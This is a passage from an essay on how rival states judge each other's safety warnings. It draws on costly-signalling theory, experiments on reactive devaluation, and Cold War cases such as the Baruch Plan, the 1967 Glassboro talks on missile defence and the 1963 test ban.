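A public appeal can also make the signal unreliable, by letting a deceiver gain from a refusal. Suppose that refusing would disgrace Belmark before its neighbours, and that a deceitful Arvia would value the disgrace at 30. If Arvia expects Belmark to refuse, it can pay 25 for the signal and still come out 5 ahead. Writing privately removes this gain. That may help to explain Katagiri and Min's finding, cited by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, that in documents from the Berlin Crisis, elites often found private statements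 more credible than public ones.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to distrust between states. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that untrustworthy states give up more by cooperating. Both kinds of state lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only an untrustworthy state also gives up what it could gain by exploiting the rival.

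The main difficulty in Kydd's two-round model is that a hostile state may cooperate in a small first round so that it can gain more by defecting in a larger second one. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, and paid them according to their choices. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for defecting against a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these two sums were reversed. Either kind earned 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who defected. The first round used the same payoffs, multiplied by a number from 0.2 to 2.

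Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign. If the first round has the same stakes as the second, a hostile player who cooperates in it to appear benign gives up 33 cents whatever the partner does. In return, the player gets a one-in-three chance of gaining an extra 67 cents by cheating a trusting partner in the second round. That chance is worth about 22 cents, so pretending isn't worthwhile. But if the first round's stakes are half as large, pretending costs only about 17 cents and becomes worthwhile. The break-even point is two-thirds of the second round's stakes. Above twice the second round's stakes, the first round becomes too risky even for benign players. Kydd's model implies that some workable range of first-round stakes always exists, however low trust is at the start.

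The participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but less strongly. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes, but when initial trust was low, they still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at those stakes. This gives some support to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other and that a signal safe enough to send usually carries too little risk to be convincing. The result is also discouraging for safety appeals, because the players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments do not.

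### Signals and indices

Belmark can also look for evidence that Arvia didn't intend as a message. Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes signals as statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap", and indices as evidence of its likely behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder equates the two with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals.

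Arvia's letter is a signal in this sense. If Belmark discovered that Arvia's agriculture ministry had been quietly buying foreign wheat for two years, or had moved its seed bank to an island, that would be an index. A ministry that privately thought the microbe safe would have little reason to do either. Such evidence is useful because it bears on what Arvia's officials believe, and they didn't produce it to persuade Belmark. But if Arvia learns that Belmark is counting its grain ships, it can buy some wheat just to make its warning look sincere. Jervis also studied this kind of manipulation. An index is therefore most reliable when faking it would be very expensive or when the sender doesn't know that anyone is watching.

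### Testing a warning

These ideas suggest some practical tests of a rival's sincerity. A test is useful only if a sincere rival is more likely to pass it than a deceitful one, and passing may be much stronger evidence of sincerity than failing is of deceit.

Belmark can ask whether Arvia warned of the danger before it had a rival to slow. If Arvian officials were worrying about root disease ten years ago, when Belmark had no microbe, they had no lead to protect. But many honest countries would fail this test, because the country that is ahead usually discovers a danger first, and by then it often has a rival close behind. Suppose three in five sincere countries would have warned early, but only one in five deceitful ones. If Belmark starts out thinking Arvia is equally likely to be sincere or deceitful, an early warning raises the chance that it is sincere to 75 per cent, while the lack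 of one lowers it only to 33 per cent.

Belmark can also consider whether Arvia will restrict its own trials. Stopping them first would be some evidence that Arvia is sincere, and admitting inspectors who could detect a secret restart would be stronger evidence. A halt that Arvia can end at will, like the Soviet Union's unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests in the 1980s, is weaker evidence because a deceiver would give up less by declaring it. Refusal is again ambiguous, since a sincere Arvia may fear that if it stops alone, Belmark will overtake it and the dangerous strain will appear anyway.

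A remedy that favours the sender is weak evidence of deceit by itself, because almost any remedy favours someone. Belmark can learn more by making a counter-offer that cuts the danger just as much without protecting Arvia's lead, such as a halt combined with shared trial data. Using the earlier figures, a sincere Arvia that also wants to stay ahead would lose 10 by accepting but keep the 40 it gains from safety, while a deceitful Arvia would gain nothing. If Arvia refuses, Belmark should still ask why, since the data might be dangerous to share.

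The most useful question is whether Belmark can check the claim without trusting Arvia. If its own biologists can grow the strain and watch it kill wheat, Arvia's motives no longer matter to the estimate of danger. Economists distinguish this from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Withholding evidence is then suspicious, because a sender with strong evidence would normally want to show it.

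Even truthful evidence can mislead if the sender chooses what to investigate. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor and a judge both start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction and may design the investigation, but must report its full result. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The design that yields the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. By the updating rule, with m at 3/7, an incriminating result raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50 per cent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent, although the prosecutor never lied. Belmark should therefore choose the tests itself, or ask biologists from a country that sells no grain to choose them.

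The microbe might kill the wheat even if Arvia fails all of these tests. The first three concern Arvia's motives, and failing the fourth may mean only that nobody can yet run the decisive experiment. The updating rule shows how far Belmark should discount the warning. If its ministers conclude that Arvia would have sent the letter whether or not the microbe was dangerous, m is 1 and their belief returns to 20 per cent rather than falling to zero, because the 20 per cent came from what they knew about the microbe before Arvia wrote. People may still go lower because of reactive devaluation, the habit of rating a proposal down because an adversary made it.

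A warning from Arvia should lower Belmark's estimate of the danger only if Arvia is more likely to send one when the danger is small than when it is great. A government that hides its real accidents and invents others might behave this way, but Belmark would need evidence that Arvia does.

Belmark's 20 per cent belief that the danger is great is too low to justify a halt that costs 50, but it may justify finding out more. Suppose Belmark could spend 5 on its own tests and learn for certain whether the danger is great. There is a one-in-five chance that the tests would reveal a great danger, in which case Belmark would halt and gain 50 after paying for the halt. That chance is worth 10, twice the price of the tests, even if Belmark doesn't trust Arvia's letter at all.

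## Does hostility make people discount warnings more than the evidence warrants?

Psychologists have studied reactive devaluation mainly by attributing the same proposal to different sources. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. It called for an immediate 50 per cent cut in long-range strategic weapons, then further cuts until no nuclear weapons remained early in the twenty-first century. Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed the plan, but the researchers told only some people this. They told others that President Reagan had proposed it, and the rest that a group of unnamed strategy analysts had written it. They counted only the answers of people who said they hadn't already heard of the plan.

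Of those who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 per cent called it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. If the analysts count as neutral, distrust of Gorbachev lowered the figure by 36 points, while loyalty to Reagan raised it by only 10.

The effect also occurs without a foreign enemy. A companion study took place at Stanford during the campaign to make the university sell its investments in apartheid South Africa. Students tended to think less of a divestment plan when they believed the university was about to adopt it.

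Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran three studies on people living amid a conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower if they thought it was Palestinian. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower if they thought it came from the other side. In a later experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, the concession always came from Israel, and Israeli Jews' opinion of it changed depending on whether they read that the opponent had accepted or rejected it.

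Governments usually make decisions in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were as susceptible as individuals to reactive devaluation and other tendencies that favour hard-line policies. Giving the group a hierarchy made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as similar-minded ones.

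The sender can make matters worse by expecting too much trust. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, quoted in Econlib (2015), observe that people think their own good intentions are obvious and so do too little to reassure an opponent. Arvia's ministers know they are frightened for the wheat, so it may not occur to them that their letter needs a year of trial data attached.

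### The proposer as evidence

Discounting a rival's proposal may still be sound reasoning. Gorbachev presumably made his proposal because he thought it would be good for the Soviet Union. What is good for one rival is often bad for the other, so an American who couldn't work out the military consequences would have been foolish to ignore who proposed it. Maoz and colleagues accept that people who are unsure of a proposal's value can reasonably learn something from who supports it.

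The ratings alone cannot show whether people gave Gorbachev's name too much weight. Suppose one person's confidence that the plan was fair fell from 80 to 44 per cent, like the survey's percentages, on learning that it was his. By the updating rule, that drop would be correct if a Soviet leader was about five times as likely to offer such a plan when it was bad for the United States as when it was fair. An American in 1986 might well have believed this, but another might have doubted it, since Soviet leaders also stood to gain from a smaller risk of nuclear war.

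One of the Israeli results fits this explanation fairly well. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought that a proposal from their own government, which was dovish at the time, was relatively bad for Israel and good for its adversaries. If people devalued proposals only because they came from the enemy, the hawks would not have devalued this one. They seem to have judged it by whether the proposer shared their goals, although dislike of a domestic opponent would produce the same result.

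People can also interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who offers them, and Maoz and colleagues examined the extent of this in their third study. This can be sensible too, because the proposer will have a say in applying the terms. If Arvia proposes to halt "field trials", Belmark might suspect that large Arvian greenhouses won't count as fields. It wouldn't have that worry if its own biologists proposed the same words.

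This defence works better for proposals than for warnings. Arvia's intentions partly determine whether a halt is good for Belmark, but they don't affect whether the microbe kills wheat. Under the updating rule, a distrusted warning should normally leave Belmark's estimate of the danger unchanged. The experiments on peace plans don't show whether people lower their estimates instead, because participants were asked whether a plan was good, not whether a danger was real.

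### Inherent bad faith

Some people come to hold a view of a rival that no friendly act can change. The standard case is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) starts from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may not match the facts, and examines Dulles's image of the Soviet Union. Holsti sorted 3,584 of Dulles's statements from 434 public documents by how hostile, strong, successful and good or bad they made the Soviet Union seem.

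When Dulles described the Soviet Union as less hostile, he also tended to describe it as weaker or its policies as failing. His overall opinion of the country hardly changed. In 1956, for example, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cuts to economic need and suggested that the men might then make more dangerous weapons. Scholars later called this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith" model of an adversary.

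An example shows why such a belief resists correction. Suppose Belmark's defence minister is 90 per cent sure that Arvia is hostile, and Arvia then opens its laboratories to inspectors. If the minister thinks a friendly Arvia would be 80 per cent likely to do this and a hostile one 20 per cent likely, the minister's belief in hostility should fall to 69 per cent. After three gestures that are equally strong evidence, it should be about 12 per cent. But if the minister thinks a hostile Arvia in difficulties would also be 80 per cent likely to open its laboratories, the gesture is no evidence either way, and the minister will still be 90 per cent sure however many such gestures Arvia makes.

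To be consistent, a minister who reasons like this must also ignore some bad news. If friendly and hostile governments are equally likely to open their laboratories, they are equally likely to keep them shut, so a refusal is no evidence of hostility. A minister who learns nothing from an open laboratory but treats a closed one as proof of hostility is counting only the evidence that points towards hostility. An observer can recognise this bias without knowing whether Arvia is hostile.

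*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a related habit in Dulles's public statements about the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Soviet disarmament efforts and his own brinkmanship. According to the paper, he tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. Someone with this habit will take Soviet friendliness as proof that firmness is working and Soviet hostility as proof that more firmness is needed. Since the policy never changes, they never find out how the Soviet Union would respond to a different one.

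Dulles may still have been right on some occasions. A hostile state that is short of money might well cut its army, as the deterrence model predicts. But the reasoning is circular if the friendly act is the only evidence of weakness and that weakness is then used to dismiss the act. Weakness normally shows in other ways, such as poor harvests or unpaid soldiers. If Arvia opened its laboratories after a record harvest, the defence minister would need another explanation. Dulles's public speeches also may not reflect what he thought, because a secretary of state who wants to keep allies from relaxing has a reason to play down every Soviet concession.

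Ordinary citizens can react in a similar way. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most in response to a costly signal, so the signal drove opinion further apart.

### Taking the rival's point of view

American politicians have often recommended an obvious remedy, which is to imagine oneself in the rival's place. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* mentions Barack Obama's willingness to look at issues from a Chinese or Iranian perspective, and Joe Biden's reported belief in "strategic empathy". Jervis's account of the security dilemma gives some reason to hope this would help, since part of the problem is that states don't see how threatening their own defensive acts look to others.

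*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested whether seeing things from the other side's perspective is a remedy, using matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Both publics showed signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma, the Chinese more strongly. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. It could backfire when people saw a threat to their identity or goals.

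Other prompts have done little better. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They asked some respondents to consider facts that theorists expect to calm a rivalry: that one can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both states have nuclear weapons, or that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

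In three experiments reported in Kertzer and Renshon's working paper, *Putting Things in Perspective*, considering the other side's view made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. Kertzer and Renshon suggest that people start from their own beliefs and fail to move far enough away from them. On this account, a defence minister who already thinks Arvia is scheming will assume so when imagining Arvia's point of view.

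But a harder attitude isn't always less accurate. The exercise might lead a Belmark minister to consider for the first time how much Arvia's lead is worth to the Arvians, and the minister's suspicion might be better founded as a result. To tell whether the exercise helps, a researcher would have to know what the rival really intends, which an opinion survey cannot reveal.

Drawing on this research, Abbe (2026) warns in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, that imagining a competitor's view, though sometimes useful, can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel threatened. Abbe therefore recommends "perspective seeking", which means collecting information that could prove one's assumptions wrong. The study also reports that East Asians are generally more flexible than Americans in adopting other people's points of view. If so, it is a little surprising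 that Kertzer's Chinese respondents showed stronger security-dilemma thinking. Perhaps this flexibility matters less when the other party is a feared rival. Abbe notes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than American observers see China.

### How to separate bias from sound inference

An experimenter could test this by fixing how much evidence a warning provides. Participants would learn that a danger is present in one case out of five, and that a computer makes the sender warn whenever the danger is present and half the time when it isn't. After a warning, everyone should put the probability of danger at 33 per cent. Half the participants would hear that the sender is a compatriot, and half that the sender is from a rival country. Because the computer decides whether each sender warns, nationality carries no information about the danger, and any difference between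 the two groups' estimates would be bias.

Real senders have motives, so a more realistic version of the experiment would let participants judge those motives themselves. The experimenter could first ask each person how often the rival would issue a warning if the danger were great and how often if it were small, then compare the person's later estimate of the danger with what those answers imply. A control group that hears no warning would also be useful. If people who hear the rival's warning think the danger is smaller than the control group does, they have probably discounted the warning too much.

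None of the experiments described here both uses real adversaries and has a standard for how much discounting is warranted. The surveys by Ross and Maoz used real adversaries but had no such standard. Yoder and Haynes used Kydd's model as a standard, but nobody in their laboratory played as an American facing a Chinese opponent. The shortfall in cooperation they found shows caution among strangers, which may have been wise if players expected one another to make mistakes.

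Receivers may also undervalue costly signals for reasons unrelated to national enmity. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments in which senders could pay to show that they were determined. Determined senders were more likely to pay, consistent with the theory, but receivers didn't give way as the senders expected. Some of what looks like hostility towards a rival's warning may therefore be a more general failure to read such signals.

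Herrmann and Kertzer come closer to isolating prejudice in *Does Anti-Americanism Exist?*, which reports three experiments in a French national survey of 2009–10. To distinguish prejudice against the United States from dislike of its policies, they compared how people judged the United States and other great powers that behaved similarly. They found relatively little anti-Americanism. However, France is an American ally, and a similar comparison in China might produce a different result.

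### From the public to officials

Most of these participants were students or ordinary members of the public, who have never had to respond to a rival government. Officials have intelligence reports, expert advice and past dealings with their counterparts. They might discount a warning less because they can check it, or more because they have learned from experience to expect deception.

Political elites and the public may differ less than they seem to. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both groups and found that political scientists had exaggerated the difference in how they make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes came from who becomes an official rather than from expertise gained in office. This makes it harder to dismiss the surveys, but it doesn't show that officials would discount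 a safety appeal by 36 points.

Officials also disagree among themselves. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts, including 255 policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called worries about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, overstated. Some read only that, while others also read that China was forgiving African debts, that the programme benefited everyone, or that China only wanted the same treatment as the United States. Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence of a consensus among Americans about how to read Chinese reassurances. Because the speaker was always Chinese, the survey cannot measure how much the speaker's nationality mattered.

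How officials reach a judgement may matter as much as who they are. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey, an analysis of texts by Cold War American officials and a case study of Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Officials may thus take a warning less seriously in a crisis than they would in a calmer period.

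In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues asked individuals and small groups to judge how determined an adversary was. The groups started with higher estimates than the individuals and revised them less when given new information. If groups judge sincerity in the same way, Arvia's letter will influence Belmark's cabinet less than the ministers' prior opinion of Arvia.

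## Why did Moscow and Beijing suspect American appeals to the nuclear danger?

Surveys can show how people rate a rival's proposal, but not what the rival meant by it. Historians can study both for several American appeals during the Cold War, because governments have released some records of what their leaders said in private. The American records are much fuller than the Soviet ones, and the Chinese records are the thinnest. It is therefore easier to learn whether Moscow and Beijing were right about American motives than how afraid their own leaders were.

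### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission of twelve countries. States would surrender the technology to an international body. This body would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would disarm in stages. It would take each step only after the matching stage of international control was in force (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

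Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Moscow wanted atomic weapons banned before any serious negotiation about control. Gromyko's draft convention would have banned them and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

The order of steps in each plan protected the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then found a reason to stop disarming, it would have kept its weapons and learned where Soviet industry was located. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Each side wanted the other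 to take the risk of trusting first, like the hunter in Rousseau's stag hunt who stays at his post and relies on his partner.

The quarrel over the veto was similar. A violator with a permanent seat on the Security Council could have blocked its own punishment, so Baruch's objection to the veto had merit. But the Soviet Union had few friends in the United Nations of 1946, and the veto was its main protection against the majority. *Memorandum by Mr. John G. Ross*, by an adviser to the American delegation, records that in late October Baruch wanted a vote before 15 November and expected to win it 10–2.

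Stalin claimed not to be impressed by the bomb. In September 1946 he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. Soviet diplomats had also played down the bomb in December 1945. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow that month, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

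But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. He would hardly have spent a ruined country's money that way on a weapon he thought trivial. In the same interview with Werth, he conceded that the American monopoly of the bomb was a threat and predicted that it would not last. He probably meant part of what he said. The Americans had only a handful of bombs in 1946, too few to defeat the Soviet Union, but they could still use their monopoly to press Moscow in negotiations, and this would work better if Moscow looked frightened. So he was probably concealing alarm about the American bomb, but there is much less evidence that he shared Baruch's alarm about a world of atomic powers.

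The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which deal largely with tactics and wording. On 12 October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to keep the American monopoly. He then told Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later.

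The Soviet delegation did move towards inspection in those six months, at least on paper, so Atomic Archive's account, in which neither side changed its position, is a little unfair to it. The timing suggests that the delegation moved because it was losing the public argument over its old position.

Baruch's conduct that autumn lends some support to the Soviet suspicion. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential", since the abolition of the bomb had to wait for a long series of conditions. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Baruch gave Gromyko three days to accept the American proposals, which displeased Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown. Baruch gave some ground on the wording, and on 30 December the commission adopted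 its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote embarrassed Moscow but brought no bombs under control, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

The evidence fits mixed motives better than bad faith. Baruch's terms would have kept the United States ahead until the last stage, but many of the people behind the plan also feared an atomic arms race. Wanting to win a vote in December doesn't show that the June offer was a ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz cites, describe the years after the war as a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up the atomic monopoly. They attribute the plan's failure to worsening relations, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics.

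Another study in Hatz's review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed to cement American dominance, and warns against AI proposals that would lock in one country's lead. But fairer terms might also have failed. Gromyko, looking back forty years later, was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb on any terms, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, Stalin would have rejected even fairer terms, because he would not have believed that the Americans meant to keep them. This is only one participant's recollection, but it is consistent with the timing of the crash programme, which began ten months before Baruch spoke.

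### Missile defence at Glassboro

In 1967 the United States made a very different appeal, against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. American officials had come to think, counterintuitively, that such defences endangered both sides.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, sets out a two-part argument against missile defences. They speed up the arms race, because the simplest and cheapest response is to build enough warheads to overwhelm them. They also make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side can shoot down 100. If the other side attacks with everything, 900 get through. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. Both sides know that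 the defence works far better against retaliation than against a full attack.

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls the summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June the first time the United States put this case to Soviet leaders. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had already heard it from the British in February, when he met the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. According to an American official's notes on that meeting, in the US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he fully understood that defences could stimulate new offensive weapons. He still thought it misanthropic to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy wanted to kill people "in the cheapest possible way". If every country perfected its defences, he said, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind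 could live in peace.

Kosygin had followed the argument, but he disagreed with it and doubted the motive behind it. He asked whether the British were trying to save the Americans money, and predicted that any money saved on defences would go into offensive missiles. He said the Americans were doing less work on missile defence than the Soviet Union was. The Americans also had many more long-range missiles at the time, so a ban on defences alone would have stopped the competition in the area where Moscow led and let the competition in offensive missiles continue.

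At Glassboro, President Johnson brought his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain the nuclear danger. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* summarises their exchanges with Kosygin, who replied that offensive weapons, not defences, were the root of the trouble. McNamara answered over lunch that he wanted to limit both, and Johnson repeated the point that afternoon. Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he again objected to talks about "defensive systems only", and Johnson corrected him again. Kosygin then said he saw little chance of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

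The Americans were puzzled. In August Llewellyn Thompson, their ambassador in Moscow, discussed the matter with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Thompson reported the conversation to the secretary of state in a letter now at the National Security Archive (1967). He had assured Dobrynin that the United States was not trying "to freeze an advantage", and he wondered whether Moscow thought the Americans wanted to leave it without a defence against a Chinese attack. Dobrynin thought there had probably been a misunderstanding. He hinted at a long debate in Moscow, in which opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that no diplomat could answer. He also thought McNamara had felt inhibited speaking at a crowded lunch, which broke up before McNamara had finished.

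McNamara seems to have believed what he told Kosygin. He also opposed a large missile defence at home, where making the argument could not slow the Soviet Union. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists ABM defence among five major issues on which he and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had failed to agree.

The Americans also did not fear that Moscow's defences would work. In a May 1966 memo, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff advised that a very small number of missiles, helped by decoys, could probably overwhelm them. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes the memo and adds that the system was later found to be able to cope with only six or seven missiles. An official who knew the defences were weak could still worry honestly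 about an arms race, since the Soviet system strengthened the case in Washington for an American one. Johnson told Kosygin that he was holding back an American system to give talks a chance.

Under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs, Johnson's administration decided in the middle of 1967 to deploy a light missile defence, as the National Security Archive recounts. To avoid provoking Moscow, McNamara justified it by the prospect of Chinese missiles. A Soviet official who had distrusted the speeches at Glassboro could have taken the decision as strong evidence for that distrust, although it owed more to American politics than to any plan to deceive the Soviet Union.

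Under the next president, Richard Nixon, American motives became harder to defend. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a May 1969 memo in which Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that banning ABMs was "probably not in our interest" because a ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He was objecting to what McNamara had presented as the chief benefit of limiting defences, that both sides would have a secure ability to retaliate. Kissinger and Nixon wanted a missile defence of their own, partly as a bargaining chip against Soviet offensive missiles.

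By then Moscow had begun to change its mind. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that ABM systems were destabilising. The following April the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money from Congress for more sites. If so, the plan failed, because the Soviet delegation showed interest and confirmed it in August. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defences, as the Soviet side had proposed. It allowed each side two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one.

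The simplest explanation for the change is persuasion. American scientists had been making the case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear danger that began in 1957, and in private talks that grew out of them. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government after conversations in 1964. Rani, who relies mostly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds good evidence that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January of that year and became more sympathetic after further meetings. Years of contact had presumably given him better grounds to trust the Americans he met than Kosygin had to trust McNamara.

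It is harder to show that the scientists then changed the government's mind. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but very little evidence of what they told him survives. Soviet officials did adopt the language of strategic stability, but Rani points out that they may have done so only because the Americans would understand it.

Another explanation is that Soviet leaders were willing to sign a treaty because missile defences were expensive and they doubted the technology. Kosygin had complained about the expense in London. In August 1970 American intelligence analysts observed that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could swamp or exhaust the system. Leaders who had given up on defence would lose almost nothing by signing a treaty and could claim a success for arms control. Rani considers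 this about as likely as Evangelista's view that some Soviet leaders were still hopeful about the technology and that the scientists' argument was decisive.

The American programme may also have changed what Moscow stood to gain from a ban. In June 1967 a ban would have stopped a system under construction around Moscow and nothing comparable in the United States. By 1970 it would also have stopped Safeguard, Nixon's planned missile defence, which worried Soviet negotiators. Moscow could therefore have changed its position on a ban without changing its opinion about stability. The timing slightly supports this explanation but doesn't exclude the others, since the scientists were lobbying and the technical doubts were growing in the same years.

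Later events suggest that persuasion was only part of the explanation. Nazarkin (2021) writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that the two sides had completely exchanged positions by the 1980s. President Reagan wanted to develop defences in space, and the Soviet Union demanded strict compliance with the ABM Treaty. The argument about stability was as sound in 1985 as it had been in 1967, but each government seems to have found it most convincing when the other had the more promising defence.

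### China and the 1963 test ban

China's quarrel with the nuclear powers was partly about whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946. In Moscow in 1957, he told other communist leaders that even if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had a large nuclear arsenal, thought this reckless. In July 1963, his party published a letter to the Chinese party pointing out that an atomic bomb destroys everything within reach, regardless of class.

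Mao, like Stalin, publicly scorned the bomb while trying to get one. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, date his decision to seek one to January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He recognised that China could hardly neutralise American nuclear strength, but thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing. Mao had good reason to look unafraid of other countries' bombs while he had none, so his remarks in Moscow are poor evidence of what he expected a nuclear war to be like, but they did alarm Khrushchev. The Soviet agreement to help China's nuclear programme began to break down in June 1959, before Moscow had delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

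In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev refused any inspection, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, so the negotiators settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground tests legal. The treaty addressed a real danger, since explosions in the atmosphere had scattered radioactive fallout over countries that had no part in the arms race, including China.

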